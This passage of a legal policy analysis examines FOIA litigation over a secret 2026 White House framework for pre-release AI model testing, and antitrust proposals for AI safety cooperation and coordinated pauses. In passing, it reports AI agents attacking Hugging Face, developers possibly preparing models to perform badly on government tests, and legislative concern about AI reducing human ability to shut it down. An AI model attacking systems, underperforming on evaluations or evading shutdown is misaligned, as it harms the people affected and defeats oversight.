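- help the government choose the trusted partners that will get the model early.

In the order's text, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to "other trusted partners", though press accounts often describe them as a period before public release. The government gets access first, then the partners, then everyone else, and the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. A hazard finding from the government's tests could therefore stay sensitive for much longer than 30 days.

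The government's access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, including rules on use and nondisclosure. Limits on use could matter as much as nondisclosure, because they could stop officials from basing export controls on a finding. But the order leaves those limits to be set in the framework.

Section 3 also disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. This helps a developer that marks a submission under the 2002 Act on critical infrastructure, because that Act excludes information filed to obtain a license or permit from protection.

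### Why the order can't guarantee secrecy

A president can't add an exemption to FOIA by executive order. Exemption 3 requires a statute, and Executive Order 14409 isn't one. The order requires agencies to carry it out consistently with applicable law, which includes FOIA.

The framework's confidentiality terms therefore have about the same legal force as a promise from CAISI. They can support a claim under Exemption 4 but can't override FOIA. The order also creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government, so a developer whose secrets got out would have to sue under a contract or another law.

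Presidents have some indirect control over Exemption 1 because it protects information that officials have properly classified under criteria set by executive order. But Executive Order 14409 calls for a classified benchmarking process and does not describe the framework as classified. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the threshold for covered models is also classified, and that policymakers had expected to see details of the framework itself.

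### Who has seen the framework

On August 3, a White House official told Axios that the framework was complete by the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Asked about publication, the official said that "just because things are unclassified" didn't mean the White House was "going to broadcast them to everyone".

The next day, White House staff went over the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* cited three sources who said only participating companies would get the details. But officials told AI firms they would hold a public event promoting the framework later that month, according to Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns*. By September 10 the White House still hadn't released the text, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported. Neither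 the government nor the companies have to publish the results of a review, or even disclose that one took place.

Most of what the public knows about the framework's contents comes from unnamed people at the August 4 meetings. They told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that a covered model is a closed-source one with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but that the framework doesn't clearly define either condition. Officials from several parts of the administration would take part in each review. The model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on employees' access.

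The account doesn't specify whose employees the limits cover, though the invited companies presumably know. Protect Democracy's lawyers assume that the limits apply to the developer's staff. If they apply to government staff instead, they would be a useful protection against leaks, and the order's reference to insider risk gives some support to that reading.

Officials also encouraged companies to submit models close to their release versions. This reduces how much the government learns about a developer's unfinished research but leaves less time to fix any problems the reviewers find.

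### Whether open-weight models are covered

Axios reported on August 4, 2026, that the framework excluded open-weight models. Earlier that day, it had reported only that the day's meetings discussed open-source models and that staff from Nvidia, a major developer of open models, attended. Protect Democracy's description of a review for closed models is consistent with Axios's later report.

The exclusion may not last. Mitchell (2026) reported in *SCOOP*, a Daily Signal article, that officials had told the industry they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Executive Order 14409 wouldn't prevent this, because its text doesn't distinguish between open and closed models. Because the framework is unpublished, the White House could also change the definition without the public noticing.

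According to Axios, the framework also says that nothing in it restricts open models once their developers have released them. This exclusion costs the government very little influence, since nobody can recall published weights. The government can influence an open model mainly before release, when a developer would want to know whether the exclusion still applied.

One practical reason for leaving out open models is that many of the strongest come from China. Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy told Axios that a voluntary American review was "never going to be the right tool" for models such as Kimi K3 or Qwen (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026).

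### From the request to the government's answer

On August 7, Protect Democracy sent FOIA requests to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, the Treasury, and the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. It asked for the text of the framework and the terms of GOLD EAGLE, the clearinghouse for software flaws. It also asked which companies were participating in or had been considered for each program, and what legal authority each program had. For anything the agencies withheld, it requested a Vaughn index (*Combined FOIA Requests*, 2026).

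The group did not ask for model test results, safeguard designs or the classified benchmark, and it did not send requests to CAISI or the NSA. The case therefore won't directly settle whether hazard findings are exempt from FOIA, but it could produce the first useful rulings on related questions.

Protect Democracy asked the agencies to expedite its requests, and FOIA gave them ten days to decide. The cyber director's office answered that it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources. The science office said the request had to be submitted another way, so the group resubmitted it on August 25. The Treasury and the Bureau of Industry and Security didn't reply in time, according to Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026).

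The group sued in the federal district court in Washington on September 1. It also asked for a preliminary injunction requiring the agencies to hand over the records, or justify withholding them, by September 30. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026) concedes that such injunctions are uncommon in FOIA cases but argues that courts grant them when records would otherwise arrive too late for a public debate. It cites a 2006 order on warrantless wiretapping records, issued while Congress was holding hearings.

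The group argued that its case was urgent partly because CISA 2015 would expire on September 30. The day after it sued, Trump signed an extension to December 11. The group had anticipated an extension in its complaint and argued that December was also close. Its other arguments for urgency didn't depend on the Act. It said that new models were going through the review every few weeks, and that independent evaluators studying the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents couldn't tell whether the government tested for that kind of failure.

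In a joint status report on September 15, the group narrowed its request to four categories, according to Bot Mutiny: the framework's text, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to AI companies, documents identifying trusted partners, and records identifying the legal authority for the two programs. It no longer asked separately for lists of every company that had taken part or been considered.

The government answered on October 30, twelve weeks after the original request. The cyber director's office, writing for all four defendants, withheld all 30 records it had found, totaling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal and noted that it followed a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny gives the following details from the Vaughn index, which the group has posted.

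| Records | Pages | Date in 2026 | Exemptions claimed |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 | July 31 | 1, 3 and 5 |
| Draft executive order on AI security | 7 | May 24 | 5 |
| 28 emails and letters to AI labs naming trusted partners | 46 | June 25 to September 17 | 1, 3 and 4 |

The index lists nothing described as terms for taking part in GOLD EAGLE. Written terms may not exist, the agencies may hold them in a form the search missed, or officials may have read the request narrowly. Protect Democracy could challenge the search as inadequate.

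Bot Mutiny found no ruling on the government's claims as of November 6, and no later ruling has been found. If the dispute goes to judgment, the judge could easily read all 60 pages in private.

### Is the framework really classified?

The government claims in its letter that unauthorized disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Judges usually defer to officials' plausible predictions of this kind. The framework might also repeat parts of the classified benchmark, or describe how the government stores unreleased models in enough detail to help a thief. An agency could properly withhold such passages.

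Exemption 1 seems less likely to cover all seven pages. Executive Order 14409 called for a classified benchmark but did not specify that the framework be classified, and the White House official's remark on August 3 implied that the framework was unclassified. Protect Democracy treats the remark as an acknowledgment. This slightly overstates its significance, since the official spoke anonymously and in general terms, but the government would have to explain the remark.

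The August 4 meetings could also weaken the claim, because officials can show classified information only to people with clearances and a need to know it. The meetings are consistent with the claim if everyone who saw the framework had a clearance, but the claim is much less credible if officials showed the same text to company staff without one.

The date of classification matters too. President Obama's 2009 order on classified information let officials classify a document after receiving a FOIA request for it, but only one document at a time and under a senior official's direction. If the framework was unclassified when Protect Democracy requested it on August 7, the government would have to show that it followed a similar procedure. The order also barred officials from classifying information to prevent embarrassment or restrain competition.

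The letter's phrase "grave damage" matches neither "exceptionally grave damage", the 2009 order's standard for top secret information, nor "serious damage", its standard for secret information. The mismatch may be loose drafting, but a judge could reasonably ask which level officials assigned to the document, who chose it and when.

The leaks described by Axios don't make the framework public in the legal sense. In FOIA cases, normally only an official disclosure that closely matches the withheld information defeats a valid classification claim. So if the government properly classified the definition of a covered model, it could still withhold that definition even though unnamed sources have already described it.

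### Can CISA 2015 cover a document the government wrote?

The government's Exemption 3 claim relies on CISA 2015, which exempts from disclosure a cyber threat indicator or defensive measure "shared with the Federal Government". The framework seems to meet neither condition, because rules for deciding who reviews a model don't describe a vulnerability and the government wrote them itself.

A few passages might qualify for the Act's exemption. Three developers commented on a draft. If one of them described a specific way to steal a model and officials repeated it in the final text, the Act should still protect that description. The government could also argue that the reported rules on secure storage and access logs are defensive measures, since they protect information systems from threats. But because the Act covers only information "shared with" the government, it would exempt those rules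 only if a company, rather than an official, had suggested them.

Neither argument justifies withholding the rest of the framework. FOIA requires agencies to separate exempt passages and release the rest, so an agency can't withhold the definition of a covered model or the steps in a review because another paragraph describes a vulnerability.

The claim is just as weak for the trusted-partner letters. A hospital's name doesn't identify a vulnerability, even if the hospital will use the model to find vulnerabilities. But the letters date from June 25 to September 17, when the Act was in force, so timing isn't a problem.

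The text of CISA 2015 doesn't support a reading as broad as the government's, so developers shouldn't rely on it. If a judge did accept that reading, developers would benefit, because the law would protect much of what officials wrote about AI security, perhaps including CAISI's own test reports, as well as developers' reports of flaws. That would fill a large gap left by Exemption 4.

A 1959 law protecting information about the NSA's functions and activities is much broader than CISA 2015. Executive Order 14409 makes the NSA's director responsible for deciding which models are covered, so the 1959 law would fit passages about the agency's role better than CISA 2015 does. It wouldn't obviously cover the Treasury's part in the framework or the terms offered to developers. Bot Mutiny mentions only CISA 2015 as the basis for Exemption 3.

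### Exemption 5 and a finished policy

In its letter, the government also claims Exemption 5 for the framework, citing that exemption's privileges for presidential communications, internal deliberations and legal advice.

The deliberation claim is strong for a draft but weak for a policy that agencies have adopted. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that Exemption 5 doesn't protect the "working law" that officials apply after a decision, as distinct from the advice they receive before it. The White House said that the framework was complete by its deadline, and the withheld copy is dated July 31, one day before that deadline. The government could argue that this copy was still a draft, but it identified the copy in response to a request for the completed text, so it would have to explain where the final version was.

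People who spoke to Mitchell said officials have also described the framework as evolving. An evolving framework isn't necessarily a draft, because agencies often revise rules, and companies follow the current version until the next one appears.

Sharing the document with developers weakens the Exemption 5 claim further. The exemption covers communications within or between agencies, and the companies at the August 4 meetings had interests of their own. The government doesn't claim Exemption 5 for the trusted-partner letters, presumably because it sent them to AI labs. If officials also gave the labs the framework, they would have trouble calling it an internal document. Their argument would be somewhat better if they only described it aloud and kept every copy.

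Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology policy group, filed his own FOIA request. He told Mitchell that the cyber director's office and the agencies carrying out the order "do not have executive privilege" and that final decisions like this one are "textbook public records". His first point is too broad, because any agency can withhold a record under Exemption 5 if it reveals confidential communications with the president.

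A 2013 case in the same district court supports Hammond's second point. The Obama administration had withheld an unclassified presidential directive on global development on the grounds that it was a presidential communication. Judge Ellen Huvelle read it in private and ordered its release, because it was a final policy that had circulated well beyond the president's close advisers. She objected to what she called governing by "secret law". Her ruling doesn't bind other judges, but the AI framework looks like a better candidate for release than the directive was, because agencies designed it and officials discussed it with people outside the government.

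Exemption 5 fits the draft executive order much better. The draft predates the signed order by nine days and includes a discussion about legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch. CBS News reported that Trump had called off an earlier signing because he didn't want to slow innovation. Comparing the draft with the final order could therefore reveal how officials changed their minds, which is what the privilege is meant to protect.

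This draft is the only record the government cites in answer to the question about legal authority. The signed order refers only generally to the Constitution and laws of the United States. FOIA doesn't require an agency to write an explanation, so Protect Democracy could win access to the framework and still not learn which statute, if any, supports it.

### The letters naming trusted partners

The government's best argument for withholding company information concerns the 28 letters and emails. The government says the trusted partners' names come from confidential customer lists that developers submitted to the cyber director's office. Customer lists are ordinary commercial information, and a rival could use them to approach a developer's best clients. Exemption 4 can cover a government letter if releasing it would reveal what a company supplied, as the appeals court held in the Boeing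 case.

The words "derive from" leave some doubt, however, because Executive Order 14409 describes the choice of partners as a collaboration. If a developer submitted 20 names and officials approved all 20, the letter would reveal the developer's list. If officials removed five and added three of their own, Exemption 4 might not cover those three, because they would not have come from the developer.

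The names must also be secret to qualify for the exemption, so an agency should release the name of any company that has announced its early access to a model, unless another exemption applies. Under the D.C. Circuit's 2023 decision on government contractors, the government also has to explain why the names are commercial in themselves, and its reference to customer lists seems to be an attempt to do that. To meet the foreseeable-harm rule, it could argue that releasing the names would make developers lose business to rivals or become less willing to identify their customers.

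Exemption 1 may be more plausible for these names than for the framework's text. Organizations with early access can use a model capable of finding serious software flaws, so a foreign intelligence service might target them to steal the model or learn what they had found. Axios reported that it was unclear whether any foreign governments would qualify as partners. If one did, its name could be diplomatically sensitive. But officials emailed the names to AI labs, so the government would have to show that it used channels approved for classified information, or explain why the names became classified only when combined into a list.

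The earliest letter is dated June 25, more than five weeks before the framework was finished. According to Protect Democracy, the Commerce Department had blocked access to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on June 12, giving the company 90 minutes to comply, and at first let only trusted partners use Mythos 5 again. OpenAI began its limited release of GPT-5.6 in late June. So officials were clearing partners before they had finished the rules for choosing them, and some of the letters may concern these two companies.

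Even if every name is exempt, the letters probably contain other material. An agency could black out the names and release the dates, the signatures, and any standard conditions on access. The government says it can't reasonably separate releasable material from exempt material in any of the 30 records. That is believable for an email of a few names, but less so for 46 pages of correspondence.

### The dispute over secret rules

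Critics mainly object that the administration treats its own procedures as if they were company secrets. Protect Democracy accepts that the benchmark can stay classified, but it wants to see the procedures, the terms of participation and the criteria for granting access, so that Congress can oversee the program and excluded companies can find out why. It argues that without the criteria, outsiders cannot tell whether officials favor particular companies or countries.

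*A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) notes that the objection comes from both left and right. Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favors light regulation, told Mitchell that there might be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". The Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, also urged the White House to release the framework. Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute called it a "de facto licensing regime" in comments to Semafor, and the left-leaning Center for American Progress reached a similar conclusion in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

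The administration didn't answer when Semafor asked why it was keeping the framework secret, and it didn't respond to repeated requests for comment from CBS News. People familiar with the August 4 meeting told Mitchell that the secrecy was defended there on the grounds that national security required it and that the framework's contents were changing. The October letter cited the legal exemptions as a further reason.

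National security is a good reason to redact parts of the framework, but it doesn't justify keeping secret what kinds of model it covers, how a company applies or whether officials may use the findings for export controls. A detailed account of the review could help a developer prepare a model to perform badly on the tests, or show a spy which office held the model's weights. Officials may also speak more openly with companies about weak security if they don't expect the terms to appear in the press.

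The argument for withholding the framework because its contents may change is weaker. An early version might confuse companies if officials replaced it a month later, but a date and version number would prevent most of that confusion. CAISI's parent agency, NIST, regularly publishes drafts and revises them.

The administration could also say that a voluntary framework isn't law, so there is no secret law. That argument would be more convincing if companies could ignore the framework without consequences. Commerce's action against Anthropic in June showed that the government had another way to restrict a model, and a developer deciding whether to volunteer for a review would reasonably take that into account. However, the export order relied on separate legal authority, and critics haven't shown that the framework itself punishes anyone for refusing.

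Publishing the framework wouldn't require the government to publish what developers tell it. FOIA applies to each record separately, so a judge could order the release of the review procedure and still let agencies withhold a customer list or a safeguard bypass. Publication might also help some developers. A developer whose file was later requested could cite the framework's confidentiality terms as an assurance of privacy under *Argus Leader* much more easily if those terms were public.

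## Proposed antitrust protections, 2026

The White House framework covers what developers tell the government but gives them no new freedom to talk to each other. The antitrust agencies have had no general guidelines on cooperation between competitors since December 2024. Several proposals in 2026 would fill that gap, but none appears to have taken effect by mid-November. Most would make it safer for rivals to exchange hazard findings. Only one, a bill in Congress, would clearly protect an agreement to delay a model.

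### The agencies' inquiry

On February 23, 2026, DOJ and the FTC asked the public what should replace the guidelines they had withdrawn. The Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission Seek Public Comment for Guidance* included joint licensing, algorithmic pricing and data sharing among its examples of possible topics. AI safety wasn't among the examples, though several commenters raised it. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said the withdrawal had left millions of businesses "in the dark".

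The agencies were still revising the guidelines on July 1, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). Mondaq's later article *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* mentioned reports that DOJ was considering updated guidance. No draft or final text seems to have followed. In mid-November the Chamber, a business lobby, was still asking antitrust experts whether AI developers needed guidance.

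### What commenters asked for

In five of the comments, supporters of new safe harbors asked the agencies to name kinds of cooperation they would normally leave alone, but disagreed about whether the largest companies should benefit. These comments came from ITIF, a technology policy think tank; the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market advocacy group; the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE); former FTC general counsel Alden Abbott of the market-oriented Mercatus Center; and Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI startups.

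ITIF and ICLE would both restore the old safety zone for companies that together hold no more than 20 percent of a market. For joint research, ICLE would set the limit at 25 percent, matching the European Union's, and would give partners a two-year grace period if their project's success pushed them over it. ITIF would presume that joint research is lawful unless it left the field with one or two competitors.

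Abbott (2026), in *Joint Public Inquiry on Potential Additional Guidance Regarding Collaboration Among Competitors*, called market shares a poor guide in such a fast-changing field. He would instead base protection on the activity, covering work such as research before a product goes on sale, safety testing and developing technical standards. He would also let companies work together to stop models from producing dangerous content, as long as safety wasn't a pretext for a cartel.

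Andreessen Horowitz's *Response to the FTC and the DOJ's Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a safe harbor that would depend on both the activity and the companies involved. Companies with market power in highly concentrated industries would not qualify. It suggests measuring concentration with the index the agencies use for mergers, the sum of the squares of each company's percentage share. Five companies with 20 percent each would score 2,000, above the 1,800 threshold for a highly concentrated market in the agencies' 2023 merger guidelines. Companies outside the safe harbor would still be judged under the ordinary rule of reason.

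The firm has an interest in this rule, which would protect the kind of startup the firm funds but not the startup's largest rivals. The rule also has a reasonable basis in antitrust law, because companies with little market power can rarely do much harm by cooperating.

The few leading frontier developers probably have a combined market share above 20 percent, so the general safety zone would not protect them if they exchanged safety findings. Andreessen Horowitz's rule might also exclude them. For cybersecurity, ICLE's proposal would protect exchanges of technical threat information regardless of market share.

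The commenters also proposed different limits on what companies may exchange. ITIF wanted the agencies to start by restoring a safety zone from their old health care policy. A third party would have to collect the data, which would have to be more than three months old. Each statistic would need data from at least five companies, with none supplying more than a quarter of it. Those conditions suit wage surveys but don't work for details of an unpatched software flaw, which are urgent and can't be averaged. ITIF proposed more tiers for data that poses little competitive risk.

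The Competitive Enterprise Institute's proposal (2026) would cover the widest range of safety topics, including models that drift from their intended behavior or produce made-up information. The institute argued that the agencies' 2014 statement on cybersecurity doesn't adequately cover safeguard bypasses or poisoned training data. It hoped that voluntary cooperation would reduce the need for heavier regulation.

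Andreessen Horowitz was more specific about what developers might need to tell each other, including ways to make a model leak its training data or bypass its safeguards, lessons from red-team tests, and how well particular fixes worked. But it wanted the agencies to remain highly suspicious of exchanges about future prices, output and "innovation plans".

In the invented example, all this would give good support to sharing the software flaw in (a) and the bypass in (b). The biological test result in (c) is harder to classify because it is safety information that also shows rivals what an unreleased product can do. Sharing the release date in (d) would remain risky under most of the proposals.

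### Sharing against copying, April 2026

In April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were sharing information through the Frontier Model Forum to detect attempts to copy their models, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). They were worried about distillation, which means training a new model on another model's answers. Bloomberg described the attempts as violations of the companies' terms of service.

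Security is a legitimate reason for this cooperation, because a distilled copy may acquire a model's abilities without its safeguards. If the copier publishes the weights, nobody can monitor how people use them. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* reports that Chinese labs have deceptively accessed American models to train open-weight ones. A White House official has said that China's Moonshot AI distilled Anthropic's Fable to develop Kimi K3.

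The companies also had a commercial reason to cooperate, because a copied model can compete with the original but costs much less to develop. Chris Meserole, the Forum's executive director, testified that American models' lead over foreign ones had shrunk from 12–18 months to 4–6 months, partly because of distillation. A longer lead gives defenders more time to prepare and American developers more time to sell their models before a cheaper alternative arrives.

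A shared commercial motive doesn't make the exchange illegal. Competing shops can warn each other about a shoplifter, even though doing so saves them all money. The legal risk depends on what the companies exchange and what they do next. Useful evidence could include suspicious accounts, the networks they connect from and patterns in how they query a model. If each company uses that evidence to decide for itself whom to block, the exchange should be fairly easy to defend. An agreement among all three to refuse service to the same customer would be close to a boycott, and the customer might be a legitimate startup that sends a lot of queries.

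CISA 2015 may not exempt this sharing from antitrust law, because a mere breach of a consumer product's terms of service isn't a cybersecurity threat under the Act. A developer would want to show that the copiers did more than that, such as using fake accounts to get around access controls. Meserole testified that the Forum's members had cautiously discussed how to identify distillation but not how to counter it.

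### The Schiff-Banks bill

On July 23, 2026, Senators Adam Schiff (D-CA) and Jim Banks (R-IN) introduced a bill that would exempt much of this cooperation from antitrust law. Representatives Bob Latta (R-OH) and George Whitesides (D-CA) sponsored it in the House. Just Security's article makes a detailed case for the bill, but its authors are not neutral because they drafted a proposal on the subject in 2025 and advised the sponsors' offices.

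The U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* covers any "non-Federal entity". The term comes from CISA 2015, where it includes companies, nonprofits and state governments but excludes foreign powers. The act sets no limit on market share, so the largest developers would qualify, as would a startup outside the Frontier Model Forum.

Companies could exchange information about six risks, which the bill defines as the potential for AI to:

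- be stolen, distilled or weaponized by China, Russia, North Korea or Iran, or by an entity one of them controls, in a way that significantly threatens national security;
- substantially help someone develop or use a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or offensive cyber weapon;
- seriously disrupt critical infrastructure;
- substantially reduce people's ability to oversee, contain or shut it down;
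- improve AI autonomously in a way that creates a substantial risk of any of the above;
- be open to unauthorized access that creates such a risk or benefits one of the four countries.

The biological test result in (c) fits this list well, although neither CISA 2015 nor the 2014 statement covers it. The bypass in (b) would qualify if it let people get help with weapons, but probably not if it only helped them write fraudulent emails. An American company that distilled a rival's model to save money would not create a covered risk unless the copying led to one of the listed dangers.

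The exchange must be in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with a covered risk, though the bill allows an insubstantial part of the activity to serve other purposes. This test could be hard to apply to cases like the April sharing, because stopping a Chinese lab from copying a model protects both national security and revenue. A court would have to decide whether protecting revenue was an insubstantial part of the purpose or only a welcome result. The receiving company would also need reasonable internal controls to limit other uses of the information.

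The bill doesn't let companies use these exchanges to fix prices, divide up markets, monopolize, boycott or share information about prices and costs. Unlike CISA 2015, it doesn't rule out sharing customer lists or information about future competitive planning. Two developers could therefore exchange release dates (d) or lists of early recipients (e) under the bill if they could prove that security was the only substantial reason.

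The FOIA clause would protect only the notice that companies must send DOJ before they coordinate a delay, and anything derived from the notice that would reveal its substance. DOJ would have to withhold this material and could use it only to decide whether to seek an injunction under the bill, so it could not pass the notice to export-control officials for their own purposes. Hazard findings that a developer gives CAISI would get no new protection.

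| Term | CISA 2015 | Schiff-Banks bill |
|---|---|---|
| Who may cooperate | Private entities | Any non-Federal entity |
| Subject | Cybersecurity threats | Six AI security risks |
| Agreements to delay a model | Not covered | Covered, with prior notice to DOJ |
| Commercial information excluded | Prices, costs, customer lists, future competitive plans | Prices and costs |
| Burden of proof | Not specified | On the company claiming the exemption |
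| FOIA exemption | Indicators and defensive measures shared with the government | Notices of coordinated delays |
| Protection from other lawsuits | For monitoring systems and sharing indicators | None |
| Expiry | December 11, 2026 | None |

If enacted, the bill would have no expiry date, so companies would not face the repeated deadlines that have caused problems under CISA 2015. No action on the bill is known since its introduction. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

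### Agreeing to pause

Antitrust law treats an agreement between developers to pause very differently from the sharing of a finding. Developers who share a finding can each still decide what to do about it, while those who agree to pause give up some of that freedom.

Felstead wrote *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) after Anthropic published an essay about AI systems that could design their own successors. Anthropic said it expected to slow or pause development if other leading developers verifiably did so too. Felstead tested the idea against a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in which evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it, and other developers are told to pause work on similar models. Work resumes once the developers have dealt with the danger and met agreed safety thresholds.

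The legal risk is low if each developer commits independently and high if the developers sign a contract with each other, which a court could condemn per se. In a middle version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead finds this easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold back another company's product.

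The terms that make a pause work well also make it easier to attack in court. Developers would trust a pause only if it had firm commitments, a duty to report failures, compliance checks and consequences for cheating. Each of those terms would help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

Even if a court applied the rule of reason, it might refuse to consider safety as a benefit, as the Supreme Court did when engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding on safety grounds. Felstead thinks a court could be more lenient about AI because the harm could be catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought the product. This argument is reasonable, but it would be risky for a company to rely on it when plaintiffs can claim triple damages.

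New agency guidelines could help a little, but they don't bind courts, private plaintiffs or state attorneys general. Felstead suggests that the guidelines describe when the agencies would apply the rule of reason to a pause. But among the commenters, Abbott would keep simple agreements on output outside any safe harbor, and ICLE would keep the old exclusion for conduct that is illegal per se.

The Schiff-Banks bill would go much further by letting companies agree to delay or limit the "release, deployment, use, development, training, testing, or evaluation" of AI if their only purpose is to reduce the covered risks. They would first have to tell the head of DOJ's Antitrust Division which risk concerned them and what they planned to restrict. They would not need approval, and the bill sets no waiting period before a restriction begins and no limit on how long it lasts.

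This provision could make pre-release consultations longer. Executive Order 14409 gives the government up to 30 days with a covered model, and Just Security reports that officials had earlier considered 90. A developer might be willing to offer 90 days but fear losing customers to a rival that offered only 30. Under the bill, the two could agree on 90 days. They could also agree to limit early access to trusted partners, since a copier shut out of one model could use a comparable one that was on sale.

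The bill can't remove every legal obstacle to the pause Anthropic described, because Anthropic wanted developers in several countries to take part and Congress can't exempt them from foreign competition law. Felstead thinks a law requiring developers to stop at specified capability thresholds would be the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term.

Enforcers have been skeptical of an exemption. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development and asked the government for a narrow waiver for some safety conversations. A few days later, FTC chair Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of AI companies that wanted new regulations and an antitrust exemption at the same time. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) reports that Ferguson was giving his personal opinion and didn't name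 Anthropic. By October, companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown, according to *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026).

Some of this disagreement comes from conflating talks about safety with agreements to pause development. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already working on safety with Anthropic and Google and saw no need for a waiver to talk about it, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He may well be right about talking, but that doesn't mean the three companies could legally agree to stop work. Stanley Woodward, who heads DOJ's Antitrust Division, also suggested that existing law leaves room for safety cooperation, and offered to meet any frontier developer with a concern. According to Mondaq, the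 2014 statement he alluded to doesn't necessarily settle whether companies may coordinate release dates or the pace of development.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a panel of antitrust experts how the law should treat rivals that agree to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities. Most opposed an exemption, and the most common answer was that guidance would be useful. One expert objected to letting agencies weigh safety against lost competition, arguing that they lack the expertise and would soon have to consider other social goals too. The published answers are anonymous and the Chamber doesn't give a count, so they are more useful as a guide to the arguments than as a measure of opinion.

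### Cartels and excluded rivals

The main objection to any safe harbor is that companies could use safety as cover for a cartel. Madhavi Singh made this argument about Project Glasswing in *ProMarket*, a University of Chicago publication. Anthropic had formed the project to give more than 40 companies exclusive early access to its Mythos model so they could find and fix flaws in important software. The members included Apple, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and JPMorganChase.

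Singh worries first about what such powerful companies might tell each other while exchanging security information and best practices. She also worries about the companies left out. Google could use Mythos to secure its browser while a smaller browser maker waited, and the smaller company's product might look less safe once everyone had the model. The project included CrowdStrike, a large security company, but not its smaller rivals, and it wasn't clear how the project had chosen its members. Singh also points out that AI developers have exaggerated dangers before, citing OpenAI's 2019 decision to hold back GPT-2.

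Singh's concern about lost business is stronger than her legal claim. A company may generally choose its own customers, so Anthropic's decision about who got Mythos isn't automatically a group boycott. A plaintiff would need evidence that members had agreed to keep others out, and Singh doesn't offer any. The case would be different if Google, which sells competing models, had helped choose which security companies got access. The same question could arise over the trusted partners in the White House program, especially if officials consulted one developer about another's list.

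Singh suggests that such groups ask DOJ for a business review. DOJ could limit what members exchange, how long their exclusive access lasts and whether they may use the model to improve their commercial products. These reviews can be slow, but Singh notes that DOJ expedited them for medical suppliers during the pandemic. She also points to plans for an AI information-sharing center, which the Department of Homeland Security would supervise.

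The Just Security article relies instead on the bill's own conditions, which it concludes would make abuse highly unlikely. Companies would have to prove their purpose, control how they used what they learned and notify DOJ of any delay. DOJ could also ask a court to stop an agreement that was likely to increase the covered risks overall, even if the companies had acted in good faith.

That seems too confident, because the bill doesn't require a court to consider how much an agreement harms competition. Suppose the three largest developers honestly believe that new models are dangerous and agree to release nothing for a year. They keep their customers, save the cost of a launch and face less pressure to cut prices. If they prove their purpose and DOJ can't show that the pause increases the risks, they have a complete defense, however much their customers lose. A smaller company outside the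 agreement could keep developing, but it might struggle if the three also controlled the cloud services it needed.

The bill could expose developers of open-weight models to boycotts. It protects agreements to limit the release or use of "artificial intelligence" without specifying that the AI must be the companies' own. Several closed-model developers and cloud providers could therefore agree not to host a competitor's open model because people might use it to build weapons. The bill's ban on boycotts wouldn't clearly prevent this, because it applies only to exchanges of information and assistance. The companies would still have to prove that security was their exclusive purpose, which should be difficult when the open model is taking their customers. Congress could reduce the risk by extending the boycott ban to agreements on delays, or by protecting only limits that companies place on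 their own models.

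## Whether weak protection keeps developers away

There is little evidence that weak confidentiality protection keeps AI developers away from pre-release consultations, though people who want stronger rules often argue that it will. American courts took the same concern seriously for decades. Under the 1974 National Parks test, they considered whether disclosure would make information harder for the government to obtain. The largest AI developers joined consultations despite weak protection, and they have more reason to worry about regulators than about records requests. Weak protection probably has more effect on what developers say after they join, which outsiders can rarely see.

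### Staying out and saying less

A developer that distrusts the protection can refuse to take part, or it can take part and withhold information. CAISI could test a model for a month without learning what the developer's own staff had found over the previous six months. The developer in the invented example could hand over its model and its biological test result, item (c), without mentioning the safeguard bypass in (b). CAISI's testers might find the bypass themselves, but they would have no leads from the developer.

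Weak protection probably reduces developers' candor more than their participation. A dated, written account of a danger is the document that a journalist, regulator or plaintiff's lawyer would most want, so a company may take part but withhold its worst finding. A count of signed agreements would not show this, because the company would still count as a participant.

### A calculation with invented numbers

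A developer that thinks only of its own interests takes part if

B > p₁c₁ + p₂c₂ + … + D

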